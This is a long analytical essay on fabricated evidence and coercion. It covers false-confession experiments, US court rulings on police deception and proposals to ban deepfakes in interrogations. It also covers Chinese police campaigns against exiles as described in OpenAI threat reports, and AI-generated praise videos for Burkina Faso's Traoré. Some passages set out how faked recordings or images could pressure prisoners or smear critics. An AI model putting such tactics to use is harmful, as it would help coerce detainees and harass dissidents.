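Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, gave students a typing task and warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The researchers made the computer crash anyway, then accused each student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent and at first denied it. Another student, secretly working for the researchers, then said either that she had seen the student press the key or that she had not seen what happened. The researchers also varied the typing speed because they expected rushed students to be less sure of what they had done.

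Overall, 69% of the students signed a confession, according to a summary in *Individual Differences and False Confessions* (Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs, 2003). The rate was 35% among those who typed slowly and faced no witness, and 100% among those who typed fast and faced the false witness. Those two groups differed in both typing speed and evidence, so the witness cannot account for the whole gap.

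Psychologists call a false confession compliant when a person knows it is false but signs it to end an unpleasant situation, and internalised when the person comes to believe the accusation. To tell the two apart, the researchers had another confederate talk to the students afterwards and noted whether they spoke as if they had pressed the key. About 28% of all the students did so, as did 65% of those who had typed fast and faced the witness. About 9% of all the students invented details of how it had happened.

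Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, replaced the false witness with a doctored video. They filmed students answering quiz questions and betting fake money on their answers. Students were to take money from a pile that served as the bank when a green tick appeared on the screen, and pay money in when a red cross appeared. Before each student returned a few hours later, the researchers edited the film to replace a tick with a cross, so that the student appeared to take money after a wrong answer. They told every student that a video showed them cheating, but played it to only half of them. Students who signed the confession would lose a £6 fee, and those who refused would have to meet the professor in charge.

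The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time. In the second version they accused the students of having taken money three times, which other volunteers had rated as much less plausible. They judged whether the students believed the accusation by secretly recording their conversations with a confederate in the waiting room.

| Experiment | Evidence | Signed | Believed it at least partly | Believed it fully |
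|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false act | Told of a video | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| One false act | Saw the video | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Three false acts | Told of a video | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Three false acts | Saw the video | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Nearly everyone signed once they heard that a video existed, so showing it did not produce more signatures. Seeing it did make people more likely to believe the accusation, most clearly when the accusation was implausible. One student who could not remember taking the money told the confederate that the video was "proof". These results give an interrogator who needs only a signature little reason to make a fake instead of claiming to have footage. A fake might be more useful to an interrogator who wants a prisoner to stop doubting the charge, since a prisoner who believes it is less likely to retract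 the confession.

A related experiment used fake footage to get students to accuse someone else, which political police often want from a prisoner. *Deepfakes in Interrogations* (Logan, 2025) reports that researchers showed students a doctored video of another participant cheating. Nearly half were then willing to testify that they had personally seen the cheating, compared with one in ten after only hearing about it.

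### From a £6 fee to a prison sentence

These experiments are a weak guide to how people behave when they face prison. The students risked a small fee or some embarrassment, and the researchers told them the truth the same day. Nash and Wade mentioned a video to every student they accused, so their results cannot show how many would have signed without hearing about one. They also acknowledged that taking the money could have been an honest mistake. People can press a key or misread a screen without noticing, but they would normally remember meeting a foreign agent. Kassin has described a similar study in which several students confessed even though they believed they would have to pay hundreds of dollars for the computer, but that is still far less serious than a prison sentence.

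Criminal cases show that false evidence can also produce confessions when the stakes are high. Healy's *Designed Deceit* recounts the case of Martin Tankleff, whom American police questioned at 17 after an attack on his parents. A detective pretended to take a telephone call, then told Tankleff that his father had come out of a coma and accused him. His father never woke up. Tankleff asked whether he could have blacked out and done it, then confessed. The police had made him doubt his own memory with only a spoken lie. He went to prison and was exonerated in 2008.

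Logan also cites the criminologist Richard Leo, who observed real interrogations and found that police used false evidence in 30% of them. Suspects confessed in 83% of cases in which police lied about the evidence and 78% of those in which they cited real evidence. The difference is small, and because detectives chose when to lie, it may reflect the kinds of suspects and cases involved.

### What American courts allow

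In the United States, a court must exclude a confession if police overbore the suspect's will, which judges decide from all the circumstances. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), police had falsely told a murder suspect that his associate had confessed and implicated him. The Supreme Court held that the lie was relevant but did not by itself make the confession involuntary. Lower courts have since accepted confessions that followed lies about fingerprints, DNA and surveillance video.

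Courts disagree about whether police may use fabricated physical evidence to obtain a confession. In *State v. Cayward* (1989), a man denied a crime until Florida police showed him two fake laboratory reports, one of them on a state agency's stationery, and he confessed. The appeal court ruled the confession inadmissible, reasoning that an official-looking document sways people more easily than a spoken claim. It also worried that the fake reports might stay in the files and later be mistaken for real evidence.

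Logan describes *State v. Patton* (2003), in which a New Jersey officer posed as an eyewitness on a fake audiotape, adding true details about the suspect to make it convincing. The suspect confessed after hearing the tape, and prosecutors later introduced it at his trial, although the jury learned that police had made it. The appeal court overturned the conviction and barred police in the state from using fabricated evidence in this way. In *Gray v. Commonwealth* (2016), Kentucky's supreme court did not impose a complete ban. It told judges to presume that a confession obtained with a fake forensic document is unconstitutional unless prosecutors can show that the document did not overwhelm the suspect and was not critical to the confession.

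Other courts see no reason to distinguish fabricated items from spoken lies. Nevada's supreme court called the distinction one "without a real difference", and a Maryland court rejected the idea that a written lie always affects a suspect more than a spoken one. Most courts that have considered the question allow police to show suspects fabricated items. An American court could therefore admit a confession that police obtained with a deepfake, depending on the state and the judge.

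### Proposals to ban deepfakes from questioning

Logan wants courts or legislatures to ban police from using deepfakes in interrogations, regardless of the other circumstances. The argument is based on the requirement that a confession be a free choice. A suspect deciding whether to confess has to estimate the strength of the case, and a convincing fake makes that estimate worthless. Many suspects don't know that police may lie about evidence, let alone manufacture it, so they have little reason to doubt what they are shown. A trial may never expose the fake, because well over 90% of American convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors may not have to disclose the deception before a plea.

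Healy proposes a similar rule, under which courts would automatically treat a confession as involuntary if police had used a deepfake to get it. In one of Healy's hypothetical cases, police alter a murder suspect's recorded interrogation, including his lip movements, so that he appears to say a second suspect planned the crime and fired the gun. They then play the recording to the second suspect. The police in *Frazier* told much the same lie verbally.

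The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin doubts that invented evidence pressures suspects more than real evidence does, because they can often tell it is a trick. Logan replies that people are bad at detecting deepfakes. But most detection studies use strangers' faces and voices, whereas a suspect may know the person on the recording well and knows whether the events it describes took place. A guilty suspect may notice a wrong detail and conclude that the police have nothing.

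People may respond to a video as if it were real even when they know it is synthetic. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes an Arizona case in which a dead man's family played an AI-generated video of him forgiving his killer. The judge knew how the family had made the video, yet called it genuine and treated the forgiveness as the victim's own. An appeal court vacated the sentence on 30 September 2026 because the video had presented words imagined by the victim's sister as his own. A suspect may be harder to sway, though, because suspects have much more reason to resist an accusation than the judge had to resist a message of forgiveness.

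Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, recommend banning all false evidence in interrogations, including spoken lies. Several American states have passed laws since 2021 that limit police deception of young suspects. The doctored-video experiments support a ban on all false evidence better than they support one limited to deepfakes. If 29 of 30 innocent students signed a confession after only hearing about a video, police barred from using deepfakes could still obtain many false confessions by lying aloud.

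### When the police can also use force

American police came to rely on deception partly because courts stopped accepting confessions obtained by violence. Kassin and colleagues trace the change to *Brown v. Mississippi* (1936), in which the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of three Black men who had been beaten until they confessed. The NKVD faced no such court when the first Moscow trial was held that year, and interrogators in Iran face none today. Interrogators who can beat a prisoner or keep him awake have much less need to deceive him. They also have less reason to worry about false confessions, since a government preparing a show trial wants the confession whether or not it is true.

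A convincing fake could save interrogators time. Before the Moscow trials, interrogators often had to break one prisoner before they could use his statement against the next. With a generated recording of the first prisoner, an interrogator today could confront the second without waiting for the first to confess. A prisoner in solitary confinement cannot call the person in the recording or ask a lawyer to check it, and private details from tapped calls would make it more convincing.

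Such a recording might break solidarity between suspects by making one believe the other has confessed. Suppose two friends will each get one year in prison if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner gets three years and the silent one gets ten. If both confess, each gets five. Each does best by staying silent if the other does too. But confessing gives a shorter expected sentence once a prisoner thinks the chance that the friend has confessed is above two in seven, or about 29%.

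Suppose a prisoner thinks there is a 20% chance that a friend has confessed, and that a recording of the confession is ten times as likely to exist if the friend did confess as if the friend did not. Seeing the recording raises the prisoner's estimate to 71%, and the prisoner talks. A prisoner who knows that the police often fake such recordings might put the ratio at only one and a half. The estimate then rises to just 27%, and the prisoner stays silent. Frequent use would therefore make both fake and real recordings less effective, though police who can use torture would still have another way to get the confession.

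Interrogators could also use generated images to make threats more frightening. The Chinese lawyer Wang Yu fainted when she saw a police photograph of her son. That photograph was real, but with an image generator her interrogators could have produced one even if he had got out of the country. Such fakes would let interrogators threaten a prisoner with harm to relatives whom the state does not hold, including those abroad.

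### No documented case so far

There appears to be no publicly documented case of interrogators, in a democracy or a dictatorship, using a deepfake to make a suspect confess. In 2025, Logan knew of none in the United States.

In the nearest recent case, a police officer in Derbyshire was under criminal investigation in June 2026 for allegedly using AI to fabricate evidence, in what was thought to be the first case of its kind in Britain (Beschizza, 2026, *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence*). *Politibetjent efterforskes* (Thomsen, 2026) reported that the allegations covered several cases and that the force had taken the officer off frontline duty. Neither account suggests that the officer showed the material to a suspect.

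Logan also states in a footnote that China has used deepfakes to create false confessions outright. Its only source is a March 2024 article in the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. The passage Logan quotes describes what the party could now do with the technology and how the party would benefit. It names no prisoner, broadcast or date, so it isn't evidence that China has done this.

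The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the practice does not exist. A fabricated confession has to be shown to an audience, and the person in it may later deny having made it, but a fake recording played once in an interrogation room can be deleted the same day. The prisoner may discover the deception only after release, by talking to the friend who supposedly informed on them, and some prisoners will never get the chance.

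## China's online operations against critics abroad

Police can interrogate only the people they hold, but many of the Chinese government's best-known critics live abroad. The government still tries to silence them through transnational repression, meaning a state's threats, harassment or violence against its critics in other countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes in unusual detail how Chinese police do this and what they use AI for.

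The description comes from a single ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement and then banned. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI could therefore read an insider's reports on the campaigns.

According to one status report, the user's province had 300 operators. Other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere, and OpenAI inferred that there were at least hundreds of staff across China. The user also described thousands of fake accounts, more than 100 tactics and posts on over 300 foreign platforms, although OpenAI refers only to "scores" of platforms in its own summary.

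All these figures come from the user's text. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a response from the dissidents' side, treats them as documented, though officials have reason to exaggerate when reporting on their own work. But some of the figures are unflattering, which makes the text more believable. The user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments.

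### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The draft plan had six parts. Operators would post hostile comments about her, accuse her of far-right leanings, and stir up anger about living costs and American tariffs. They would also pose as foreign residents, using fake email accounts to send complaints to Japanese politicians, and spread praise of conditions in Inner Mongolia.

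ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that included five of the six parts, leaving out only Inner Mongolia. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, so the refusal deprived them of little more than some help with planning.

OpenAI could also check the status report's claim that the operators had launched a Japanese hashtag, which translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont". It found small numbers of posts using the hashtag from late October. Few outsiders would have known such a rare phrase, so this is better evidence of inside knowledge than a description of a well-known campaign would be. Hardly anyone saw the posts OpenAI found. The most popular YouTube video had four views, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms had already removed almost 200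 of the campaign's accounts, so some more successful posts may have disappeared.

One X account took part in both this campaign and the harassment of dissidents. Its operator used the hashtag against Takaichi in November 2025. In January of that year, the account had posted nine replies insulting the Chinese dissident Li Ying and Safeguard Defenders, the group that documented China's televised confessions. One reply was a meme mocking the group's founder, Peter Dahlin, whose scripted confession Chinese police had filmed in 2016.

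### Fake deaths, forged papers and posters

Some of the tactics in the status reports left public traces. The user said operators had used a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone to announce the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. VOA's Chinese service reported in October 2023 that such material had spread widely that August, and OpenAI found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary on 24 August. Anyone with ordinary photo-editing software could have made these images, so a generator would mainly have helped the operators produce more versions.

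The user also described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. Publishing such information requires a source for it, but not AI. The user called the website the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which is the logo of a site that OpenAI exposed in 2024 as part of Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts. In 2023, Meta attributed the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

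Another tactic was to use the platforms' rules against dissidents. By the user's account, operators insulted the activist Hui Bo on X until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also created dozens of accounts like his, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. In November 2025 OpenAI saw that X had restricted the real account and that several impostors appeared in the search results, but it could not establish whether the complaints had caused the restriction. This method needs many accounts and perhaps a simple program to file the complaints. The user mentioned AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence for some false complaints on one occasion, but people can fake a screenshot without AI.

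OpenAI found no outside evidence for two more serious claims. One was that operators had posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. In the other, a Chinese security official said operators had forged papers from an American county court and presented them to a social media company, hoping it would remove a dissident's content or account. The official added that nobody had completed the attempt, but that it showed potential. Forgery and impersonation don't require AI, although a language model could help a Chinese officer write convincing legal English.

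Claims about pressure inside China also rely on the user's account. Officers might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online as if the posters were authentic. An image generator could have produced the photographs, but without real posters the relatives would not have learned that someone knew where they lived.

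### What AI contributed

The operators used ChatGPT mainly for office writing. None of the campaign material that OpenAI found online appeared to come from its models. The operators may have made some of it with other companies' tools, since one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons of Takaichi as AI-generated.

The user described teams using AI more widely, for translation, writing posts, internal documents, profiling and monitoring. According to the user, they relied largely on open-weight models that they ran themselves, most of them Chinese. One monthly report named the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and YOLOv8, which finds objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used them. If they had, no company would have seen their prompts, so the records of a ChatGPT account probably understate how much AI the police used.

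Even so, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo described the operations to reporters as "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). If one province really employed 300 operators, AI had not yet removed the need for a large staff.

AI also did not solve the problem of finding an audience. OpenAI concluded that using AI-generated content did not by itself determine how many people saw a post. A police unit can generate thousands of comments in an afternoon and still have almost no readers. The clearest evidence in OpenAI's report comes from a Russian operation, in which a user generated seven posts with one prompt and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. The most successful post had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least successful had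 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. This was a single batch and the wording varied, so it does not show how much follower counts matter. But AI wrote all six posts, so its involvement cannot explain the difference in views.

### The harassment of Li Ying

Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li", is a Chinese painter who moved to Italy to study. During the protests against China's Covid restrictions in November 2022, people inside the country sent him photographs and videos, which he published on X. His account now has 2.2 million followers.

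A second OpenAI report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), describes an attempt to use ChatGPT against Li. It says the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They spent most of their effort telling Americans that data centres were raising electricity prices, but they also asked ChatGPT for public information about Li and for short insults to post at his account. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him, and the campaign as a whole attracted little genuine engagement. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, and the other campaign in the report had spread false claims about the company. But OpenAI also disclosed something unflattering, that its models had written much of the material about electricity prices.

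Li had faced more than insults for years. In November 2022 state security officers visited his parents in Anhui province. Safeguard Defenders' *Teacher Li* says that officials then came every day until mid-December and threatened to block the couple's pensions. For a time afterwards, every post Li published brought another visit. In April 2023 he found his Chinese bank and payment accounts frozen. Yuan's *Li Ying. L'altoparlante* (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy wrote to the Milan language school where he worked, accusing him of fraud, and that he lost his job. He moved home four times in a year, and at his most isolated he stayed indoors for two weeks.

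Police in China also telephoned Li's followers and told them to unfollow him. After more than a hundred people reported such contacts to him, Li posted a warning on 25 February 2024, and about 200,000 followers left within days. His audience later recovered, but the brief loss was far larger than any effect OpenAI could trace to fake accounts. The followers had good reason to fear the police, who knew their names and could arrest them.

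The fake accounts affected Li more than his readers. By the spring of 2024 he was waking up to hundreds of automated replies, which attacked his parents first in words and later with pornographic drawings. Li said he had expected consequences for dissent, but the nastiness of the attacks shocked him. As a test, he added Xi Jinping's name and picture to his posts. The attacks stopped and the replies began to praise him, so the accounts were probably responding automatically to names or images. It is unclear whether the drawings were made with AI.

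Li was also harassed at his flat in Turin, where two men sprayed the Italian word for rape on the door in October 2024 while he watched through a security camera. In March 2026 the Italian authorities ordered the expulsion of eight Chinese nationals suspected of spying on dissidents, according to ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists. Safeguard Defenders' *Italy expels 8 Chinese on national security grounds* says the orders followed years of investigation into the campaign against Li.

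That October, Milan prosecutors finished investigating ten suspects and prepared to ask for a trial. Radio Free Asia reported that prosecutors suspect four of them of running a group that persecuted dissidents under the direction of Chinese police. Members of the group allegedly followed Li, searched his rubbish and took items from his letterbox. Two Italians are suspects in the graffiti attack. No court has yet tested these accusations.

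Li told the broadcaster in November that the campaign was like a boxer's combination of punches. It combined public smears, private threats, pressure on friends and relatives to cut him off, and people following him in the street. He said it had left him isolated and unsure how to trust anyone, because both Chinese people and Italians had taken part. He thought he had prevented worse by keeping evidence, calling the police at once and going to the press each time.

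The user in OpenAI's February case claimed that harassment had made some dissidents post less or give up altogether. OpenAI could confirm only that Li, Hui Bo and a third target were still active at the end of November 2025. It is hard to judge from these three how often harassment works, because people who give up are harder to find and less likely to speak to journalists.

### Critics the state cannot film

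Fabricated images can hurt an exile even when their maker is unknown. Carmen Lau, a former district councillor in Hong Kong, fled to Britain and continued to criticise Beijing. Someone then posted letters to every flat in the building where she had lived in Maidenhead, a town near London, and to a few nearby homes. The Fuller Project's *The market for spyware is growing* reports that each letter carried a deepfake of a naked woman with Lau's face and advertised sexual services in her name. Lau thought the pictures looked authentic and did not know which neighbours believed them. She became uneasy about going out, and in December 2025 she took a break from work and public life. She believes people acting for China sent the letters, but cannot be certain.

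AI mattered more here than in the forged court papers because it gave the sender a realistic picture of a private scene that never took place. A skilled photo editor could have made such a picture without AI, but with more effort. Laura Harth of Safeguard Defenders also faced a campaign of AI-generated sexual images, according to an analysis by the Berlin research institute MERICS quoted in IANS's *China broadens transnational repression, targets global digital rights movement* (2026). Harth published the images herself and said the shame belonged to her attackers.

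Other fakes attribute invented words to critics. In January 2025, Spamouflage accounts posed as Safeguard Defenders and called for the overthrow of the Spanish government after the deadly floods in Valencia (Guilbert, 2025). Graphika, the research firm that exposed the accounts, thought such impersonation was almost certainly meant to discredit human rights groups and disrupt Western politics. Fulde-Hardy (2026) found in *Save the Date for Spamouflage* that the network also circulated altered flyers for a Safeguard Defenders event and for Tibetan and Uyghur protests in June and July 2025, apparently to keep people away.

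These false statements resemble a fabricated confession because they make real critics appear to say something that damages them. Chinese police cannot film Li or Lau as they would a prisoner, so they would have to fake a video of either one repenting. Such a fake would extend a familiar form of propaganda to people the police cannot arrest. It would not spare an exile any coercion, because the police could not have forced the exile to record the video.

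Neither OpenAI report describes a fabricated confession attributed to an exile. One reason may be that the exile could deny it the same day, as Li could to his 2.2 million followers on X. A fake aimed at viewers inside China would be more likely to be believed, since censors block X there and could suppress his denial on Chinese platforms.

The police can also put pressure on exiles by threatening relatives who stayed behind. These threats are harder to dismiss than a deepfake, because the police know where the relatives live. In *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, prepared for Canada's refugee board, Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026) treat such threats as a specific feature of how the Chinese government monitors people abroad. Relatives can also supply authentic footage that an exile will not, as Aziz Isa Elkun's mother did when a CGTN crew filmed her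 denouncing him.

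## Synthetic praise for rulers in Burkina Faso and Venezuela

Most of the fakes described so far accuse or discredit somebody, but generative AI can also produce praise for a ruler. Authoritarian governments have long extracted such praise from real people through rallies, signed pledges and public apologies.

Captain Ibrahim Traoré receives a great deal of synthetic praise. In September 2022, aged 34, he seized power in Burkina Faso, a French-speaking West African country fighting a jihadist insurgency. He has since suspended the constitution and broken with France, the former colonial power, while moving closer to Russia. Admirers compare him to Thomas Sankara, the anti-imperialist officer who led the country until soldiers killed him in 1987.

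### Invented speeches and songs

According to BBC's *Burkina Faso* (2025), a wave of online support for Traoré started in April 2025, after an American general accused him in the US Senate of using the country's gold reserves to protect his regime. Late that month, hundreds of AI-generated videos of him began to appear on African social media. In one video, Beyoncé climbs onto an armoured vehicle in combat gear while a song asks God to protect Traoré. Users uploaded more than 40 celebrity music videos of this kind to YouTube within a week. AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta* (2025) describes another, with over two million views, in which R. Kelly, a singer serving 30 years in an American prison, appears to praise Traoré.

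The fake speeches are more solemn. In one, Traoré appears to list Africa's minerals and ask why the continent is still poor. It had an audience of over 26 million, according to New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen*. Burkina Faso has only about 24 million people, so much of that audience was probably abroad.

Another speech, 25 minutes long, received 626,000 likes on Facebook. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025) matched it to a photograph of Traoré at a summit in St Petersburg in July 2023. The creases in his uniform were the same, and a small red light on his arm matched the microphone in the photograph but not the one in the video. His right ear briefly appeared twice. The figure in the video gave his age as 34, but Traoré was 37. Someone had probably animated the photograph and added a synthetic voice.

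The earliest copy that Full Fact found, on YouTube, carried a notice that it was entirely fictional, but such notices are easily lost. Another video, viewed 4.5 million times, told of a flight attendant who asks Traoré to give up his business-class seat to a Frenchman. It was also labelled as fiction, but the BBC found many YouTube channels retelling the story as a real event.

The videos' influence is hard to judge from their view counts. New Lines found 144 million views for the top 100 videos on the TikTok accounts it studied, but two-thirds of those accounts featured one of two rival Sudanese generals instead of Traoré. A view also doesn't mean the viewer believed the video or thought more highly of its subject afterwards.

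### Who makes the videos

Some people who make these videos earn money from them. Oguji Nnamdi Kenneth, a Nigerian admirer of Traoré, told the BBC that his R. Kelly video had earned $2,000 from YouTube for 1.8 million views, or about $1.10 per thousand. He said he was not trying to deceive anyone. Several of the accounts New Lines Magazine studied offered courses on how to profit from viral AI videos.

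HumAngle's *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints* traced seven videos from May 2025 to three YouTube channels that carried advertising. Two of the channels opened within nine days of each other, and all seven videos came out within ten days. HumAngle concluded that a single team, apparently in France, was behind them. If so, people in France were making money from speeches in which Traoré denounces Western colonialism. But HumAngle relied largely on AI language models to compare the wording and link the videos to a single team, and YouTube users can hide their real location.

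The junta also has an organised online following, the Rapid Communication Intervention Battalions, or BIR-C. In July 2026 the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) accused Traoré of creating it. According to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso* (2026), RSF described a mix of activists, anonymous accounts and people close to the government, including a serving minister, who spread propaganda and harassed journalists. PlaneteAfrique's *Désinformation au Burkina* (2026) adds that RSF obtained leaked messages from one of the group's WhatsApp chats. In one exchange, someone using a number that RSF attributes to the defence minister asked members to spread a false story linking his Ivorian counterpart to terrorists. RFI's *Burkina Faso* reported that the communications minister responded on 3 August that the government was proud of the BIR-C's work.

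The minister's praise shows that the government endorses the group, but not that the group made the AI videos. The most direct evidence that it did comes from a single anonymous Burkinabè communications specialist, who told AFP that some people spreading the material wanted money and others worked for the BIR-C. In *The cyber-fueled cult of Ibrahim Traoré*, Olaigbe (2026) writes that Traoré himself has used deepfakes to hide his record. He has benefited from them, but that doesn't show that he ordered them.

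Sources also disagree about Russia's role. AFP's Burkinabè source ruled out direct Russian links, while an American researcher said some reports had established them. The evidence is firmer in neighbouring Mali, where a study described in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) found that Russia's Africa Corps, a military force, was using AI propaganda with far more sophistication than the jihadists or separatists.

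### Venezuela's synthetic newscasters

Earlier videos from Venezuela were more clearly connected to a government because state television broadcast them. In early 2023, a fictitious channel called House of News en Español published reports in which English-speaking presenters played down the country's economic problems. Viewers could easily have mistaken the presenters for foreign journalists.

The presenters, Noah and Daren, were two of 93 avatars offered by Synthesia, a London company, according to The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023). Synthesia paid actors and models for their likenesses. A customer could choose an avatar, type a script and receive a video of the avatar reading it, without a camera, a studio or further contact with the actor.

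Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) reported that state television had broadcast the videos. A well-known presenter on the state channel VTV also repeated the avatars' figures and claimed that people were discussing them in the United States and much of Latin America. Nicolás Maduro, then president, rejected the suggestion that his government was behind the videos. "It is not artificial intelligence, it is popular intelligence," he said, and did an impression of a robot. The broadcasts show that the state spread the videos, but not who commissioned them.

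In January 2023, people in West Africa had already received clips in which the same company's avatars, posing as Americans, urged the Burkinabè to back Traoré's new junta. Vice could not establish who had made them (*Someone Made AI Videos of 'Americans' Backing a Military Coup*, 2023). One avatar introduced herself as Alisha, a Pan-Africanist, and mispronounced the word. A researcher told Vice that the Venezuelan clips were also in broken English, but that this did not matter because their intended Venezuelan audience would not really notice.

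The people who modelled for the avatars learned later how their faces were being used. According to International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm*, the actor Dan Dewhirst had needed the income and believed the company's assurances that nobody would misuse his likeness, but then learned that it was appearing in videos supporting Maduro. According to Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup*, Mark Torres, a London creative director who had also modelled for Synthesia, said he was in shock after seeing one of the propaganda clips. By 2025, the makers of the Traoré videos no longer needed paid models, because they could use a celebrity's face and voice without permission.

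### Viewers who knew and approved anyway

Many people who shared the Traoré speeches thought they were real, but others knew they were fake. One that the British-Nigerian singer Patti Boulaye posted on LinkedIn drew over 300 comments. HumAngle found that many commenters thought it was real, while a sizeable share recognised it as a fake and embraced it anyway. When one user pointed out that it was a deepfake, a US-based pan-Africanist replied, "So what?" Boulaye asked critics not to throw the baby out with the bath water, and posted another Traoré speech.

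A viewer of the minerals speech wrote, "If this is AI, then let AI lead us." John Mutuma, a law student in Nairobi, told New Lines that he shared such clips. "Even if they're not real, they speak to a truth I feel inside," he said. For viewers like him, the clips' appeal does not depend on whether they are real, so a fact-check does not address it.

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) found a similar attitude among people who make political content. The researchers conducted 55 interviews with 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. The 35 in Taiwan were fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who track or counter propaganda. The 37 in India also included influencers, political consultants and advertisers who produce it. The researchers sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether they were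 flattering or hostile.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fakes", such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into other languages |
| Derogatory | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders' faces swapped into a comic film scene | "Deep fakes", such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

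The study uses "deepfake" more narrowly than usual, to mean hostile portrayals that hide their use of AI. Interviewees had expected these to dominate but saw few. Deception was not the main purpose of the AI content, and one Indian consultant had made an image of a candidate deliberately cartoonish, saying that people who understood the message "do not care whether the image is real". Making the use of AI obvious also protected creators, who feared defamation charges and the loss of reputations they had spent years building.

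The R. Kelly song is a soft fake in this scheme, since few viewers could think that Kelly recorded it in prison. The speeches are harder to classify. They are flattering, and many copies give no sign that they were made with AI, but there is no evidence that Traoré authorised them.

The study is a limited guide to Burkina Faso. Daepp and colleagues interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so their findings about creators' motives come from India. They also did not measure what audiences believed, so the claim that obvious fakes persuade as well as hidden ones is mainly the opinion of people who sell them. Indian creators also have to worry about the courts and their clients, whereas someone in Ouagadougou who invents praise for Traoré has little to fear from Traoré's government.

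### What compelled praise does that a fake cannot

Rallies and pledges are useful to a ruler partly because they publicly commit the people who take part and expose those who refuse. Czechoslovaks who signed petitions for the death penalty in 1952 committed themselves by name, and anyone who refused stood out. Cambodian activists who apologised on camera lost friends and allies. A song in which a synthetic Beyoncé praises Traoré doesn't commit anyone to him, and officials cannot use it to identify people who withhold their support.

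Compelled praise can also mislead citizens about what others think. Preference falsification means publicly expressing views one does not hold because the honest view is dangerous. Someone who sees neighbours cheering may conclude that nobody else opposes the ruler, even if half of them are pretending. Celebrity videos cannot easily have this effect, because R. Kelly's opinion does not show what the neighbours think. Fake comments from ordinary citizens would work better. Indian creators told Daepp and colleagues that they used AI to vary the wording of mass posts so that the posts would look less like a paid campaign. In an experiment the study cites, people were more likely to see a true consensus in varied posts than in identical ones.

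Most of the best-known Traoré videos are also in English, and much of their audience is outside his control. Boulaye, her American defender and Mutuma all live in other countries. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that Traoré content had spread as far as Vanuatu and Papua New Guinea. ISS African Futures' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* argues that fakes inflate rulers' popularity and drown out scrutiny, but also notes that the largest numbers of posts about Traoré often come from outside Burkina Faso. Praise from people he cannot arrest does not reduce the number he coerces at home. A clip that a fan in Nigeria can make for advertising money is also very weak evidence of a government's strength, though propaganda may show such strength even when it persuades nobody.

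Traoré draws real crowds. Olaigbe reports that thousands gathered in the capital on 30 September 2026 for the fourth anniversary of Traoré's coup. Many of them may well admire him, but a crowd is a poor measure of support where criticism is so dangerous.

### Conscripting the critics

The commentator Kalifara Séré disappeared in mid-2024 after he questioned images of Traoré giving blood and was summoned by the media regulator, according to RSF's *Who are the four journalists that disappeared in Burkina Faso?* That October, an official said Séré and two other missing men, the columnist Adama Bayala and the newspaper editor Atiana Serge Oulon, had been conscripted into the army. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Burkina Faso* records that Séré was free by July 2025 and Bayala by September.

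Armed men took Oulon from his home on 24 June 2024. In May 2026 RSF reported that the security forces had secretly detained him, and called his conscription "a smokescreen", according to Africanews (2026). Detainees described sleeping on bare floors, drinking toilet water and being beaten with ropes and branches. ABC News' *Burkina Faso junta secretly detained journalist and others, advocacy group says* adds that one of Traoré's security officers personally warned detainees not to talk after their release. Oulon was still missing in June 2026, when Human Rights Watch (2026) and other groups marked two years since his abduction.

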